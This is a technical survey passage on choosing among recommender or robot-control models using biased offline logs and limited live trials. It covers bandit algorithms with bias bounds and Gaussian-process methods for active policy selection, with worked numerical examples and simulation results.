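An algorithm cannot tell from the logs alone whether they still reflect current click rates. Suppose the logs show a click rate of 5.0% for model A and 4.5% for C, a retired model, with enough traffic for both that sampling error is negligible. C is worse than A if nothing has changed, but users' tastes may have changed so that C would now get 5.5% while A still gets 5.0%. The logs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can distinguish them only by using C to serve live requests.

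An algorithm that relies on the logs benefits from rarely serving C if C is worse. If it gives C 500 of the next million requests, it then loses only two or three clicks. But C would get about 23 clicks from those requests at a rate of 4.5% and about 28 at 5.5%, and chance typically moves the count by about five. The algorithm would therefore often keep serving A even if C had become better, and lose nearly 5,000 clicks. An algorithm that ignored the logs would lose at least roughly 250 to 280 clicks whether C was better or worse, by the bound of Lai and Robbins.

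Cheung and Lyu turn this into a theorem. In their construction, rewards have variance 1, and the logs give arm 1 a mean of 0 and arm 2 a mean of $-T^{-\beta}$, where $T$ is the number of live rounds and $\beta$ lies between 0 and ½. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the logs are accurate and that a method beats ordinary UCB, with an expected regret of at most $C\,T^{\beta-\varepsilon}\ln T$ for some constant $C$ and some small $\varepsilon$. Each use of arm 2 costs $T^{-\beta}$, so the method uses it at most $C\,T^{2\beta-\varepsilon}\ln T$ times on average.
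2. Leave the logs alone and raise arm 2's live mean by $h = 1/\sqrt{C\,T^{2\beta-\varepsilon}\ln T}$, which makes arm 2 the better one when $T$ is large. Each use of arm 2 provides evidence of $h^2/2$ that its mean has changed, so all of them together provide at most ½, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.
3. This is too little to detect the change reliably. The method keeps using arm 1, and its regret grows at least in proportion to $T^{1-\beta}$. That is faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the rate that ordinary UCB guarantees in both situations, apart from a logarithmic factor.

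None of these steps depends on the size of the logs, so the theorem holds even for unlimited logs. Zhang and colleagues prove an analogous theorem for a seller who can choose any price in a range.

Yang and colleagues give a version for best-arm identification: a method that needs unusually few live trials when the logs are accurate must need unusually many in a situation where they mislead. Their formal statement limits the number of logged outcomes for the second arm and gives that arm different logged means in the two situations. Their discussion extends the conclusion to unlimited logs, and an inequality from their proof leads there more directly. To keep its error probability below $\delta$, a method must be able to tell the true live means $\mu_a$ and logged means $\mu_a^o$ from any alternative, marked with a prime, in which another arm is best:

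$$\sum_a N_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu_a') + \sum_a N_a^o\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a^o,\mu_a^{o\prime}) \ge \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

As before, $N_a$ and $N_a^o$ count the live and logged outcomes. If the bias can take any value, one alternative has exactly the same logged means as the truth. The second sum is then zero however large the logs are, so all the evidence must come from live requests. For A and B, the minimum returns to 32,200 live requests, the same as with no logs.

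Both results concern guarantees that must hold for every possible bias. A team that thinks a large shift is unlikely may still shorten its test by trusting the logs, but it is relying on its own judgement, which it cannot check by analysing the logs.

### Two intervals for each model

The solution is to assume a bound on the bias. For each model $a$, the team must know a number $V_a$ such that $|\mu_a^o - \mu_a| \le V_a$. Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB, which aims for low regret, and Yang and colleagues' LUCB-H, which aims to find the best arm, both use $V_a$ to compute two confidence intervals for each model's live mean.

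One interval uses only live outcomes. The other is centred on the average of all outcomes, live and logged, and its half-width (again adjusted for the variance of the rewards) is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(Kt/\delta)}{N_a^o+N_a}} + \frac{N_a^o}{N_a^o+N_a}\,V_a.$$

The first term allows for chance and shrinks as data of either kind accumulates. The second allows for bias, which enters the combined average in proportion to the logs' share of the data. If $V_a$ is correct, both intervals are valid, so the algorithm can use the lower of the two upper limits and the higher of the two lower limits.

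After 10,000 live requests with A, the live interval extends 1.11 percentage points on either side. Adding A's million logged outcomes reduces this to 0.11 points if the bias bound $V_A$ is zero and to 0.21 points if it is 0.1 points. If $V_A$ is one point, the combined interval is hardly narrower than the live one. If $V_A$ is two points, the combined interval is wider, so the algorithm does not use it.

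For each model, MIN-UCB takes the lower of the two upper limits, then serves the model with the highest result. LUCB-H takes the lower of the two upper limits and the higher of the two lower limits. It then proceeds like LUCB, except that its leader is the model with the highest upper limit rather than the highest average.

### How much biased logs can save

The benefit depends on a discrepancy term,

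$$\eta_a = V_a + (\mu_a^o - \mu_a),$$

which lies between 0 and $2V_a$. It adds the assumed bound to the actual bias, including its sign. Logs that understate an inferior model are helpful, because they make it easier to dismiss. With $\Delta_a$ for the gap, LUCB-H's guarantee subtracts

$$N_a^o \max\left\{1-\frac{4\eta_a}{\Delta_a},\,0\right\}$$

from the number of live trials for each inferior model. In MIN-UCB's guarantee, the corresponding factor is $(1-\eta_a/\Delta_a)^2$, and it falls to zero only when $\eta_a$ reaches the whole gap. For A, whose gap is 0.5 percentage points, these formulas credit the following shares of the logged outcomes:

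| A's logged click rate | Bias bound (points) | $\eta_A$ (points) | Credited by MIN-UCB | Credited by LUCB-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95% | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5.00% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 81% | 60% |
| 5.05% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 64% | 20% |
| 5.00% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 56% | 0% |
| 5.60% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

LUCB-H's guaranteed saving disappears at $\eta_A = 0.125$ percentage points, a quarter of the gap. With accurate logs, the team is therefore guaranteed a saving only if it knows in advance that A's click rate has moved by less than this amount.

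The algorithm does somewhat better than its guarantee. In a typical run at an error probability of 5%, it would need about 107,000 requests per model when $\eta_A = 0$, 138,000 when $\eta_A = 0.05$ and 205,000 when $\eta_A = 0.125$, compared with 256,000 for LUCB without logs. The logs stop saving requests when $\eta_A$ reaches about 0.17 points. All these tests are longer than the ordinary A/B test.

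Yang and colleagues' formula also needs care when the logs are lopsided. It counts only the inferior models' logs, and its proof assumes the best model has the same saving as its closest rival. This is reasonable if the logs cover both about equally. For A and B, the formula would give B the saving from A's million outcomes and imply that almost no testing is needed, although B needs about 8,100 outcomes of its own even when A's click rate is known exactly.

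Cheung and Lyu prove that no method that performs reasonably on every problem with the same bias bound can save much more regret than MIN-UCB. They also give a guarantee that holds whatever the gaps between the models are. In that guarantee, the logs improve on the usual rate only if the largest bias bound is well below about $\sigma\sqrt{K/T}$ (adjusted here for variance), which is 0.03 percentage points with two models and a million live requests. The bound has to be smaller for longer experiments, because live data eventually gives a more accurate estimate of each model than a log with a fixed error can.

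Neither algorithm benefits when all models share the same bias, although a parallel test removes this kind of bias from the comparison. Suppose both models had served in December and logged click rates of 5.6% and 6.1%. The logs would rank them correctly and show the right gap. But each model's bias bound would have to be at least 0.6 points, and the logged outcomes would not improve either algorithm's guarantee. Yang and colleagues' lower bound on live trials depends on the difference between the logged means, so it does not rule out a method that makes better use of such logs. Such a method would need a bound on how far the gap has moved, which may be easier to justify than a bound on each click rate.

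### Simulations and a wrong bias bound

Yang and colleagues simulated five arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. In one set of problems, the best arm had a live mean of 0.8 and the others 0.4. In the other set, the means fell in equal steps from 0.8 to 0.4. In the misleading logs, the mean was too low for the best arm and too high for the rest, so a wrong arm looked best. In the helpful logs, these errors were reversed. In the mixed logs, the means were too low for the best arm and two others, and too high for the remaining two. The bias bound was 0.4 for the best arm and 0.2 for the rest.

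With misleading logs, LUCB-H needed about as many live trials as LUCB without logs. It needed far fewer with helpful logs, and the number fell sharply as the logs grew. With mixed logs, the number was in between because the algorithm used the logs of some arms and ignored those of others. Raising the bias bound for the inferior arms from 0.2 to 0.4 made the tests with helpful logs notably longer.

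The helpful logs understated every inferior arm by 0.2, the most the bias bound allowed, which makes $\eta_a$ zero. None of the three kinds of logs was accurate. In the first set of problems, accurate logs with the same bounds would have given $\eta_a = 0.2$, twice the value at which the guaranteed saving disappears.

Yang and colleagues also tried bounds that were too small. With bounds of 0.1 or 0.15 for inferior arms whose true bias was 0.2, the tests were still about as short as before. When the bound was also too small for the best arm, the biased logs could make LUCB-H take longer than LUCB. These experiments measured how long the tests took but not how often they ended with the wrong arm, which is the more serious risk.

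The retired model C shows how that can happen. Its click rate is 4.5% in its very large logs, but its live rate is now 5.5%. With a bias bound of 0.1 percentage points, C's upper limit is about 4.6% and A's lower limit is about 4.9%, so LUCB-H would stop after one request per model and recommend A. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026), which studies rewards that depend linearly on features of the request and the option, also warns that a method that underestimates the bias may rely too heavily on old data and carry that data's errors forward.

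Overestimating the bias is much safer than underestimating it. Cheung and Lyu ran MIN-UCB on four arms and found that it matched ordinary UCB when the bound on the bias was loose and did better when the bound was tight. HUCB1, which always treats the logs as unbiased, was less stable.

### Where a bias bound could come from

Cheung and Lyu, and Yang and colleagues, suggest choosing $V$ using statistical estimates of how far two datasets differ, cross-validation, earlier logs or expert judgement. Cross-validation compares parts of the existing data, so it can measure past variation but not a change after the last record. A company can also check how much A's click rate moved between the same months in earlier years, or compare offline and live results for past models, as Facebook has done to learn the bias. The largest recorded shift is a sensible guess for $V$, but the next shift may be larger.

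*Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which extends MIN-UCB to choosing several arms at once, does not estimate the bias from live trials, for two reasons. If the bias is small, estimating it may take more live trials than the logs save, and if it is large, the logs are of little use anyway. The first problem is severe for A, because measuring its live click rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 182,000 requests, three times as many as the entire A/B test of A against B.

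A team that has to guess $V$ can still use its guess in the short test that serves only B. It declares B better only if B's click rate exceeds A's logged rate by more than chance and $V$ together could explain. To keep an 80% chance of success, the test needs $15{,}200/(1-\eta_A/\Delta)^2$ requests. With accurate logs, this is 23,750 requests at $V = 0.1$ points and 60,800 at $V = 0.25$ points. The parallel test also needs 60,800 requests but doesn't need a bias bound. The B-only test is therefore worth considering only if the team is confident that A's click rate has moved by much less than half the gap.

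Few teams can be that confident when the improvement is of a realistic size. With a relative gain of 0.25%, half the gap is only 0.125% of A's click rate. But a clearly poor model with a live click rate of 3.0% trails B by 2.5 points. If the logs are accurate and the bias bound is 0.3 points, about half of that model's logged outcomes still count toward LUCB-H's guarantee. Logs of uncertain quality are therefore better suited to discarding weak models than to choosing between close ones.

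### Doing without a bound

Some algorithms do not need a bound on the bias, but their guarantees can be weaker. ARRoW-CB, from 2019, tries several weights for combining logged and live data and reserves a share of the traffic for random exploration. Cheung and Lyu show that for a plain choice among $K$ arms, its regret guarantee is at least of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is no better than the guarantee for exploring first and then committing to one arm, with no logs at all. With two models and a million requests, $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 12,600, while $\sqrt{KT}$, the usual rate for UCB, is about 1,400. ARRoW-CB's guarantee can be better than that of learning from live data alone when the task is to choose among many policies that react differently to each request, provided that the logs are close enough to current conditions.

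Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler procedure for pricing, called RCO3:

1. For about $T^\alpha$ rounds, with $\alpha$ below ½, charge the lowest or the highest allowed price at random and estimate demand.
2. Compare this estimate with the one from the logs.
3. If they are close, charge the price that the logs recommend for all the remaining rounds. Otherwise, ignore the logs and run an ordinary live algorithm.

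The risk is a bias just too small for the test to detect. With a million rounds and $\alpha = ¼$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 32 if the logs are accurate and sufficiently varied, 1,000 for learning live, and about 32,000 under the worst undetected bias. A longer test reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss. In simulations with 5,000 rounds, RCO3 beat the live algorithm when the bias was small, did worst when it was intermediate, and matched the live algorithm when it was large enough to detect.

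Bias in the logs does less harm in pricing than in model selection. Revenue changes little near the best price, so an error of $V$ in estimated demand reduces revenue by only about $V^2$ per round. A company that picks the worse of two models loses the full difference in average reward between them on every request.

### Protecting the company's current performance

Another approach limits how much an experiment may lose compared with what the company was already earning. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) starts from two opposite rules. UCB gives most of the early traffic to a challenger that has no logs. LCB serves the model with the highest lower limit, so it keeps the familiar incumbent and may never try the challenger. LCB is safer for short experiments with uneven logs, while UCB is better for long ones.

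Their algorithm, OTO, switches between the two rules by means of an exploration budget. It first computes a cautious baseline, somewhat below the reward that the logs promise. Serving LCB's choice adds at least a fixed amount to the budget, and serving UCB's choice may use some of it up. OTO follows UCB only while the budget, including what LCB could still add in the remaining rounds, is positive. With high probability, its average loss per request relative to the logged policy is at most $(1+\alpha)\beta$, where

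$$\beta = \frac{\sum_a\sqrt{N_a^o}}{\sum_a N_a^o}\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)}$$

measures the uncertainty of the logs and $\alpha$ sets how freely the algorithm may explore. Its regret against the best arm is at most that of UCB plus a term proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta)$. The best results in their experiments came with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1.

If A has a million logged requests, the live run is planned for another million, $\alpha = 1$ and the chance of failure is 2%, the permitted loss is about 0.27 percentage points (adjusted for the variance of clicks). Over the first 10,000 requests, OTO would get at most 27 fewer clicks than expected from A alone. Giving all of those requests to a challenger with a click rate of 4.5% would lose 50 clicks.

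These guarantees assume that logged and live rewards have the same distribution, so OTO does not solve the problem of biased logs. It is particularly vulnerable to them because its lower limits can rise but never fall. If A's logs come from December and overstate its live reward, the algorithm will keep a lower limit for A that is too high, no matter how many live requests yield lower rewards. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) also assumes that the two distributions match. Its algorithm, LinOtO, applies the budget to options described by a list of features, so its regret depends on the number of features rather than the number of options.

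*Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Thompson sampling, which ranks models by random draws, to biased logs, but again requires a known bound on the bias. Taking the lower of a draw based on live data (the live draw) and a draw based on all the data (the combined draw), by analogy with MIN-UCB, could make the best model look too poor. The paper's algorithm, Anchor-TS, therefore scores each model by the median of three numbers: its live average, its live draw, and its combined draw, shifted upward to allow for the bias. For example, if a model's live average is 4.8%, its live draw is 5.3% and its combined draw is 5.0%, the score is 5.0%. If misleading logs raise the combined draw to 6.1%, the score rises only to 5.3%.

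In the regret guarantee for Anchor-TS, an inferior model's logs stop helping once $\eta_a$ reaches a third of the gap, but the best model's logs count in full. Li and colleagues tested Anchor-TS on ten arms over 10,000 rounds, averaging the results over 50 runs. With logs that reversed the true order of the arms, it had the lowest regret of all the algorithms they compared. They usually set the bias bound to each arm's true bias and never set it lower, so the results do not show what happens when a team underestimates the bias.

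Their experiments also qualify the claim that MIN-UCB is never worse than ignoring the logs. On a harder problem with accurate logs, it had higher regret than ordinary UCB. Logged data about the best arm had lowered that arm's upper limit, so the algorithm needed more trials of the other arms to rule them out. Cheung and Lyu's theorem does not exclude this, because it compares upper bounds on regret, not regret itself. A company whose incumbent is still the best model has logs of this kind, with many records of the incumbent and few of its challengers.

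## Simulated tests of methods that compare many models at once

Most of the algorithms described so far estimate each model's mean reward separately, so testing one model provides no information about the others. This is acceptable with two candidates, but with 200, an A/B test that needs 30,400 requests per model would need about six million in all.

Much of that traffic would be wasted because the candidates usually resemble one another. Engineers often produce hundreds of models by varying a few training settings, and models with similar settings make the same decision on most requests. If one performs badly, the others probably will too. Dai and colleagues at Spotify and Konyushkova and colleagues at DeepMind used these similarities to judge untried candidates. Both groups used a statistical tool called the Gaussian process, tested their methods mainly in simulation, and published them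 at the start of the decade.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Suppose an unknown function $f(x)$ gives the mean reward of a model trained with setting $x$. Before any trial, the process gives $f(x)$ a normal distribution for every $x$, with mean $\mu(x)$. It also gives a covariance $k(x,x')$ for every pair of settings. This covariance function is the kernel, and it determines which inputs count as similar, as Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. With a single setting, the kernel they use is

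$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance before any trial and $\ell$ is the length scale, which controls how quickly the similarity fades. The rewards of two models have a correlation of 0.78 if their settings are half a length scale apart, and of only 0.02 if they are two length scales apart.

Now suppose the team tries setting $x_1$ and observes a reward $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The estimates for all settings change at once:

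$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,\big[y-\mu(x_1)\big],$$

$$k_{\text{new}}(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{k(x,x_1)\,k(x_1,x')}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the observed and the expected reward. Each estimate moves by a fraction of that difference, and the fraction is larger for settings more similar to $x_1$. The uncertainty also shrinks most near $x_1$. The next trial uses the same formulas with the new means and covariances.

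### Acquisition functions

An acquisition function turns each candidate's mean and uncertainty into a score, and the team tests the candidate with the highest score next. Suppose the best click rate so far is 5.0%. Candidate X has an estimated click rate of 5.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and candidate Y has an estimate of 4.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

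| Acquisition function | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement: the chance of beating 5.0% | 84% | 42% |
| Expected improvement: the average gain over 5.0%, counting a loss as zero | 0.11 points | 0.15 points |
| Upper confidence bound: the mean plus two standard deviations | 5.3% | 5.9% |

Probability of improvement favours X, which is almost certainly a little better, while the other two functions favour Y, which is probably worse but could be much better. Favouring Y is sensible while further experiments remain. When the budget runs out, the team ignores the acquisition function and recommends the candidate with the highest mean.

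### Spotify's single reward predictor

Dai and colleagues point out two drawbacks of fitting the Gaussian process to the models' overall results. The process needs a short numerical description of every model, which is hard to find when the candidates have different architectures. Fitting to overall results also reduces an experiment with thousands of users to a single average.

The method instead applies the Gaussian process to individual reactions. The process takes a request and a decision as input and outputs the expected reward, so one predictor trained on all the logs can score every candidate. User and item identities have no natural numerical scale, so the method learns a position for each user and item in a space of a few dimensions.

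To score candidate $i$, take $T$ stored requests and list every possible decision for each. Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ hold the predicted rewards of all these pairs, $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ their covariances, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ the probabilities with which the candidate would take each decision. The candidate's overall reward then has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbf{p}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu \quad\text{and variance}\quad \frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathbf{p}_i^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\mathbf{p}_i.$$

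(The published variance formula has $T$ where it should have $T^2$.) The covariances matter because prediction errors on similar decisions don't cancel out when averaged. If the predictor overrates jazz albums, it will overrate every model that shows many of them, however many requests the team uses.

The procedure, which Dai and colleagues call automated online experimentation, has four steps:

1. Deploy a first model and fit the reward predictor to the reactions it collects. Older logs can help here too.
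2. Compute a mean and a variance for every candidate.
3. Deploy the candidate with the highest expected improvement.
4. Add the new reactions to the data, refit the predictor and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Exact calculations with a Gaussian process take time proportional to the cube of the number of records. Dai and colleagues therefore summarise the data with one or two thousand artificial points, which makes the time proportional to the number of records.

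### Separating noise from uncertainty

The variance in step 2 must describe uncertainty about the mean reward and exclude the randomness of individual reactions. Suppose users have clicked on 5,000 of 10,000 showings of an item. The standard error of its click rate is half a percentage point, so there is little left to learn about that rate. But the next user's reaction is still as unpredictable as a yes-or-no outcome can be, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

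If the method used the variance of single clicks, it would treat this well-known item as the most uncertain and favour models that show it. More data would not help, because each click would still be just as random. Dai and colleagues therefore compute the variance from the predicted click probability, which becomes more certain as data accumulates.

### Ten thousand classifiers and ten recommenders

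In their first simulation, Dai and colleagues trained 10,000 candidate classifiers to recognise letters of the alphabet. They trained every classifier on the same 200 examples but varied two training settings over a grid of 100 by 100. In each of 20 rounds, one classifier processed 200 new cases, and the only feedback to the method was whether each answer was right. The search therefore used 4,000 new cases and deployed at most 20 of the candidates.

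The second simulation used ten recommenders and film ratings from the public MovieLens dataset. In each of five rounds, the deployed recommender made five suggestions to every user.

Four of the five baselines used off-policy estimates, either IPS or doubly robust, and deployed the candidate with the highest estimate or the highest expected improvement. The fifth fitted a Gaussian process to the models' overall results. The table shows the simple regret after the last round, averaged over 20 runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

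| Method | 10,000 classifiers | 10 recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Automated online experimentation | 0.0029 (0.0033) | 0 (0) |
| Doubly robust, expected improvement | 0.013 (0.016) | 0.0063 (0.024) |
| Doubly robust, highest estimate | 0.020 (0.024) | 0.032 (0.039) |
| IPS, highest estimate | 0.024 (0.036) | 0.039 (0.048) |
| IPS, expected improvement | 0.042 (0.042) | 0.038 (0.043) |
| Gaussian process on overall results | 0.059 (0.15) | 0.023 (0.043) |

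A gap of 0.0029 means that the chosen classifier was on average 0.29 percentage points less accurate than the best of the 10,000. The lead over the best baseline is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The evidence from the recommenders is weaker. Spotify's method picked the best recommender in every run, from the first round on, but its lead over the best baseline is only about 1.2 standard errors. That baseline's average of 0.0063, with such a large spread, suggests that it also chose well in most runs and badly in one or two.

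The baselines had some handicaps. The doubly robust estimates for the classifiers used logistic regression, a simpler reward predictor than the Gaussian process, so the results don't show how much of the lead came from better predictions and how much from a better choice of experiments. Giving both methods the same predictor would have been a fairer test. The last baseline was given only the recommenders' names, so it could not use results from one recommender to estimate the performance of another. The choice of acquisition function made little difference, though expected improvement did slightly better than the other two.

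### DeepMind's active offline policy selection

Spotify's method assumes that the overall reward is an average of immediate reactions, so it doesn't apply to robots or game-playing programs, where each decision affects the next. Konyushkova and colleagues instead apply the Gaussian process to the candidates themselves. In each trial, they run one candidate from start to finish and record its total reward, called the return.

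They need a measure of similarity between candidates and obtain it from the decisions the candidates make. They run every candidate on the same 1,000 stored situations and compute the average distance $\bar d$ between the actions of each pair. For actions chosen from a fixed list, this is the share of situations in which the two disagree, so recommenders A and B would be 0.3 apart. The covariance between candidates $i$ and $j$ is

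$$k(i,j) = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d(i,j)}{\ell}\right).$$

This calculation needs no live trials and works for any architecture. It assumes candidates that act alike earn similar returns, which can fail if a single rare decision determines the result.

The method also uses logs for a warm start, treating each candidate's off-policy estimate as a first, noisy observation of its true value. It then repeatedly runs the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound (the mean plus five standard deviations) and updates all the estimates.

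### One update by hand

Suppose a team has three robot controllers. Before seeing data, it expects each to earn a return of 50, with a variance of 100. Controllers 1 and 2 act alike and have a correlation of 0.8. Controller 3 behaves so differently that its correlation with them is nearly zero. The off-policy estimates are 70, 60 and 57, with an error variance of 180.

Because these estimates are noisy, the Gaussian process pulls them towards 50, giving means of 58, 57 and 52.5. Controllers 1 and 2 end up with almost equal means, since controllers that act alike are unlikely to differ by ten points. Each now has a variance of 54, and their covariance is 36.

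Controller 1 has the highest upper bound, so the team runs it once. It earns only 40, which is 18 less than expected. If a single run has a noise variance of 54, the new means are

$$58 + \frac{54}{54+54}\,(40-58) = 49 \quad\text{and}\quad 57 + \frac{36}{54+54}\,(40-58) = 51.$$

| | Off-policy estimate | Mean before the run | Upper bound before | Mean after the run | Upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
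| Controller 1 | 70 | 58 | 94.7 | 49 | 75.0 |
| Controller 2 | 60 | 57 | 93.7 | 51 | 83.4 |
| Controller 3 | 57 | 52.5 | 92.6 | 52.5 | 92.6 |

One disappointing run of controller 1 has lowered the estimate for controller 2 by six points, although nobody has run controller 2. Controller 3 now has the highest mean and upper bound, so the team runs it next. The full method also re-estimates the noise levels and the length scale after every run.

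### Results in three simulated domains

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated movement tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games. They drew 50 candidates at random for each movement task and 200 for each of the others, and repeated every experiment 100 times. The off-policy estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation, which learns from the logs to predict a candidate's total future reward.

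On every movement task and every game, their method did at least as well as choosing by logs alone and at least as well as testing all candidates equally often. On the robot-arm tasks as a group, it reached less than half the simple regret of choosing by logs alone in fewer than 100 runs, or less than one run for every two candidates. On two of these four tasks, however, the logs alone were hard to beat, and the method only approached their result. Testing all candidates equally often, with a separate average for each, did worse than the logs alone at the budgets tested.

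They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Starting from off-policy estimates always improved the results considerably. Sharing information between similar candidates helped in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other, and it helped most when there were many candidates. When the number of candidates rose from 25 to 200, testing all candidates equally gave much worse results, but the full method's results hardly changed because the added candidates were similar to the existing ones. Choosing each trial by its upper bound was generally better than choosing at random, although the exact acquisition function again made little difference.

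A company with live users also cares how often a method runs bad candidates. The full method gave the worst tenth of the candidates between 0.2% and 1.4% of the runs, depending on the domain, while equal testing gave them 10% to 12%. Although the full method isn't designed to avoid poor candidates, it rarely runs them because one bad run lowers its estimates for all the similar ones.

These results are slightly flattering for the movement tasks, because Konyushkova and colleagues chose the form of the kernel using three of the nine.

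### Poor offline estimates

Konyushkova and colleagues tried eight off-policy estimators on the movement tasks, with a budget of 50 runs. Live trials improved on the initial choice in every case. But some estimators, including importance sampling, had large errors and even ranked candidates in roughly the wrong order on some tasks. Starting live trials from those estimates could lead to a worse final choice than starting with no estimates.

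Part of the problem is that the method assumes the errors in the estimates are independent. On a task where a robot inserts a peg, fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated all the candidates from one training algorithm, and the candidate chosen from logs alone fell short of the best by 88% of the gap between the best and the worst. Because candidates from the same algorithm behave similarly, their high estimates reinforce one another in the Gaussian process. This similarity later speeds up the correction, since a poor live run lowers the estimates for all of them. A team with few live trials should therefore first compare its off-policy estimates with live results for past models.

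### A test with a real robot

Konyushkova and colleagues also used 36 controllers for a real robot arm that stacks objects of different shapes. In each experiment, they drew 20 of them at random and looked for the best one. Each evaluation consisted of five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects.

The off-policy estimates were already very good, correlating at 0.84 with the true returns. The method found a better controller than the one chosen from the logs alone after somewhat fewer than 200 evaluations, or up to 1,000 stacking attempts. The improvement was small for that many attempts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that practical constraints often limit robot evaluations to between 10 and 60 trials.

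The team also used the Gaussian process to predict the returns of 69 versions of its best controller, saved at different stages of training. It tested only the five most promising on the robot. All five did better than the version the team had been using, by 1.6% to 5%. The 5% figure probably exaggerates the gain because it is the highest of five measurements.

### Simulated users and real ones

The simulations of recommenders and classifiers can't show how well a method would predict real reactions, because the experimenters generated the outcomes. In the MovieLens simulation, Dai and colleagues treated every missing rating as a zero and converted it into a response probability of 5%, while a one-star rating became 23%. The simulated users were therefore more than four times as likely to respond to a film they had given one star as to one they had never rated. A recommender that mostly suggested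 unrated films would have scored badly, even if some of those films might have become favourites.

The simulated users also never changed. At a company that runs two-week tests, 20 rounds would take about nine months, and a reaction from the first round would be out of date by the end. Spotify's method would give it the same weight as a reaction from yesterday, and one conference reviewer of the paper by Dai and colleagues objected to this. Two reviewers found the evidence unconvincing without tests on real users. Later simulations leave out change over time too. Turrin and colleagues draw their prompts at random from fixed datasets, so the language model that is best at the start of a stream is also best at the end.

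Dai and colleagues had every candidate answer at random 5% of the time so that they could include off-policy estimators in the comparison. These baselines still had little useful data, because a deployed classifier gave each of the 25 letters other than its first choice only 0.2% of the time, and some records therefore had weights of nearly 500. The random answers may also have helped Spotify's method by adding records of decisions that no deployed model would otherwise have made. A production system that always shows its first choice would not produce such records, and the simulations don't show how the method would perform without them.

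DeepMind's candidates also differed far more than most production models do. In one task, swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, returns ranged from 0.5 for the worst candidate to 31.5 for the best. A few runs can reveal a difference of that size, but not a 0.25% difference between recommenders, however well the method shares information between them. These simulations are therefore better evidence that a method can discard poor candidates than that it can choose among good ones. Facebook has used a related Gaussian process on live traffic.

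### Replayed trials and other surrogates

Later researchers have replaced some of the invented outcomes with recorded ones. Liao and colleagues ran a robot arm 2,331 times in three tasks, covering every feasible combination on a grid of object positions, table heights and camera angles. They then replayed the results to compare ways of choosing which combinations to test. With a limit of 100 trials, choosing each trial with a surrogate model typically took 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy of random testing. Their aim was to map the strengths and weaknesses of one controller for each task, not to choose between several. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) shares information across both controllers and tasks, and accounts for some trials requiring more effort than others.

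The Gaussian process is no longer the obvious surrogate. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, a deep ensemble, which is a group of neural networks trained from different random starting points, gave the best results. The surrogate is uncertain where the networks' predictions disagree. *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) concludes that no surrogate is best for every problem and that using a Gaussian process by default is seldom justified. It trains a classifier that uses simple features of the dataset to recommend one of four surrogates.

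The number of labels that careful selection saves also depends on how close to the best the chosen model must be. Turrin and colleagues measured this with more than 130 language models on ten datasets. Their method needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative on all ten datasets to find a model within 0.1% of the best. To find one within 2.5%, it saved no labels on three datasets and needed 20% and 28% more on two others. A team that only needs a good model may do as well with a simpler method.

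Another approach is to use logs only to draw up a shortlist. *RACE* (2026) ranks saved versions of a robot controller by comparing their actions with those in recorded successful runs, without any new trials. This could penalize a version that solves the task in an unusual way. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), AI agents propose and train new recommenders, rank the pool by offline and available live results, and send the top few to live traffic. A shortlisting system is easier to build than a surrogate that covers all candidates, but a good model ranked too low may never get a live test.

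### Evaluating candidates or improving them

All these methods treat the candidates as fixed. If a model can keep learning from live data, the team has to divide its live budget between measuring candidates and fine-tuning them (training them further). A mediocre candidate that improves quickly may then be a better choice than the current leader.

Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues studied this problem in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, a conference paper published in May 2026. They trained 16 candidates for each of 16 simulated robot datasets and allowed 160,000 live steps. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to the best result any candidate could have reached with fine-tuning.

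| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose by off-policy estimate, no live steps | 31.0 |
| Choose by off-policy estimate, then fine-tune that candidate | 36.7 |
| Measure all 16 candidates equally, no fine-tuning | 78.5 |
| Adaptive selection and fine-tuning | 85.0 |

Most of the improvement came from measuring the candidates. Testing them equally, for 10,000 steps each, came within half a point of 79.0, the best candidate's score without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the candidate that looked best in the logs achieved little because that candidate was usually poor.

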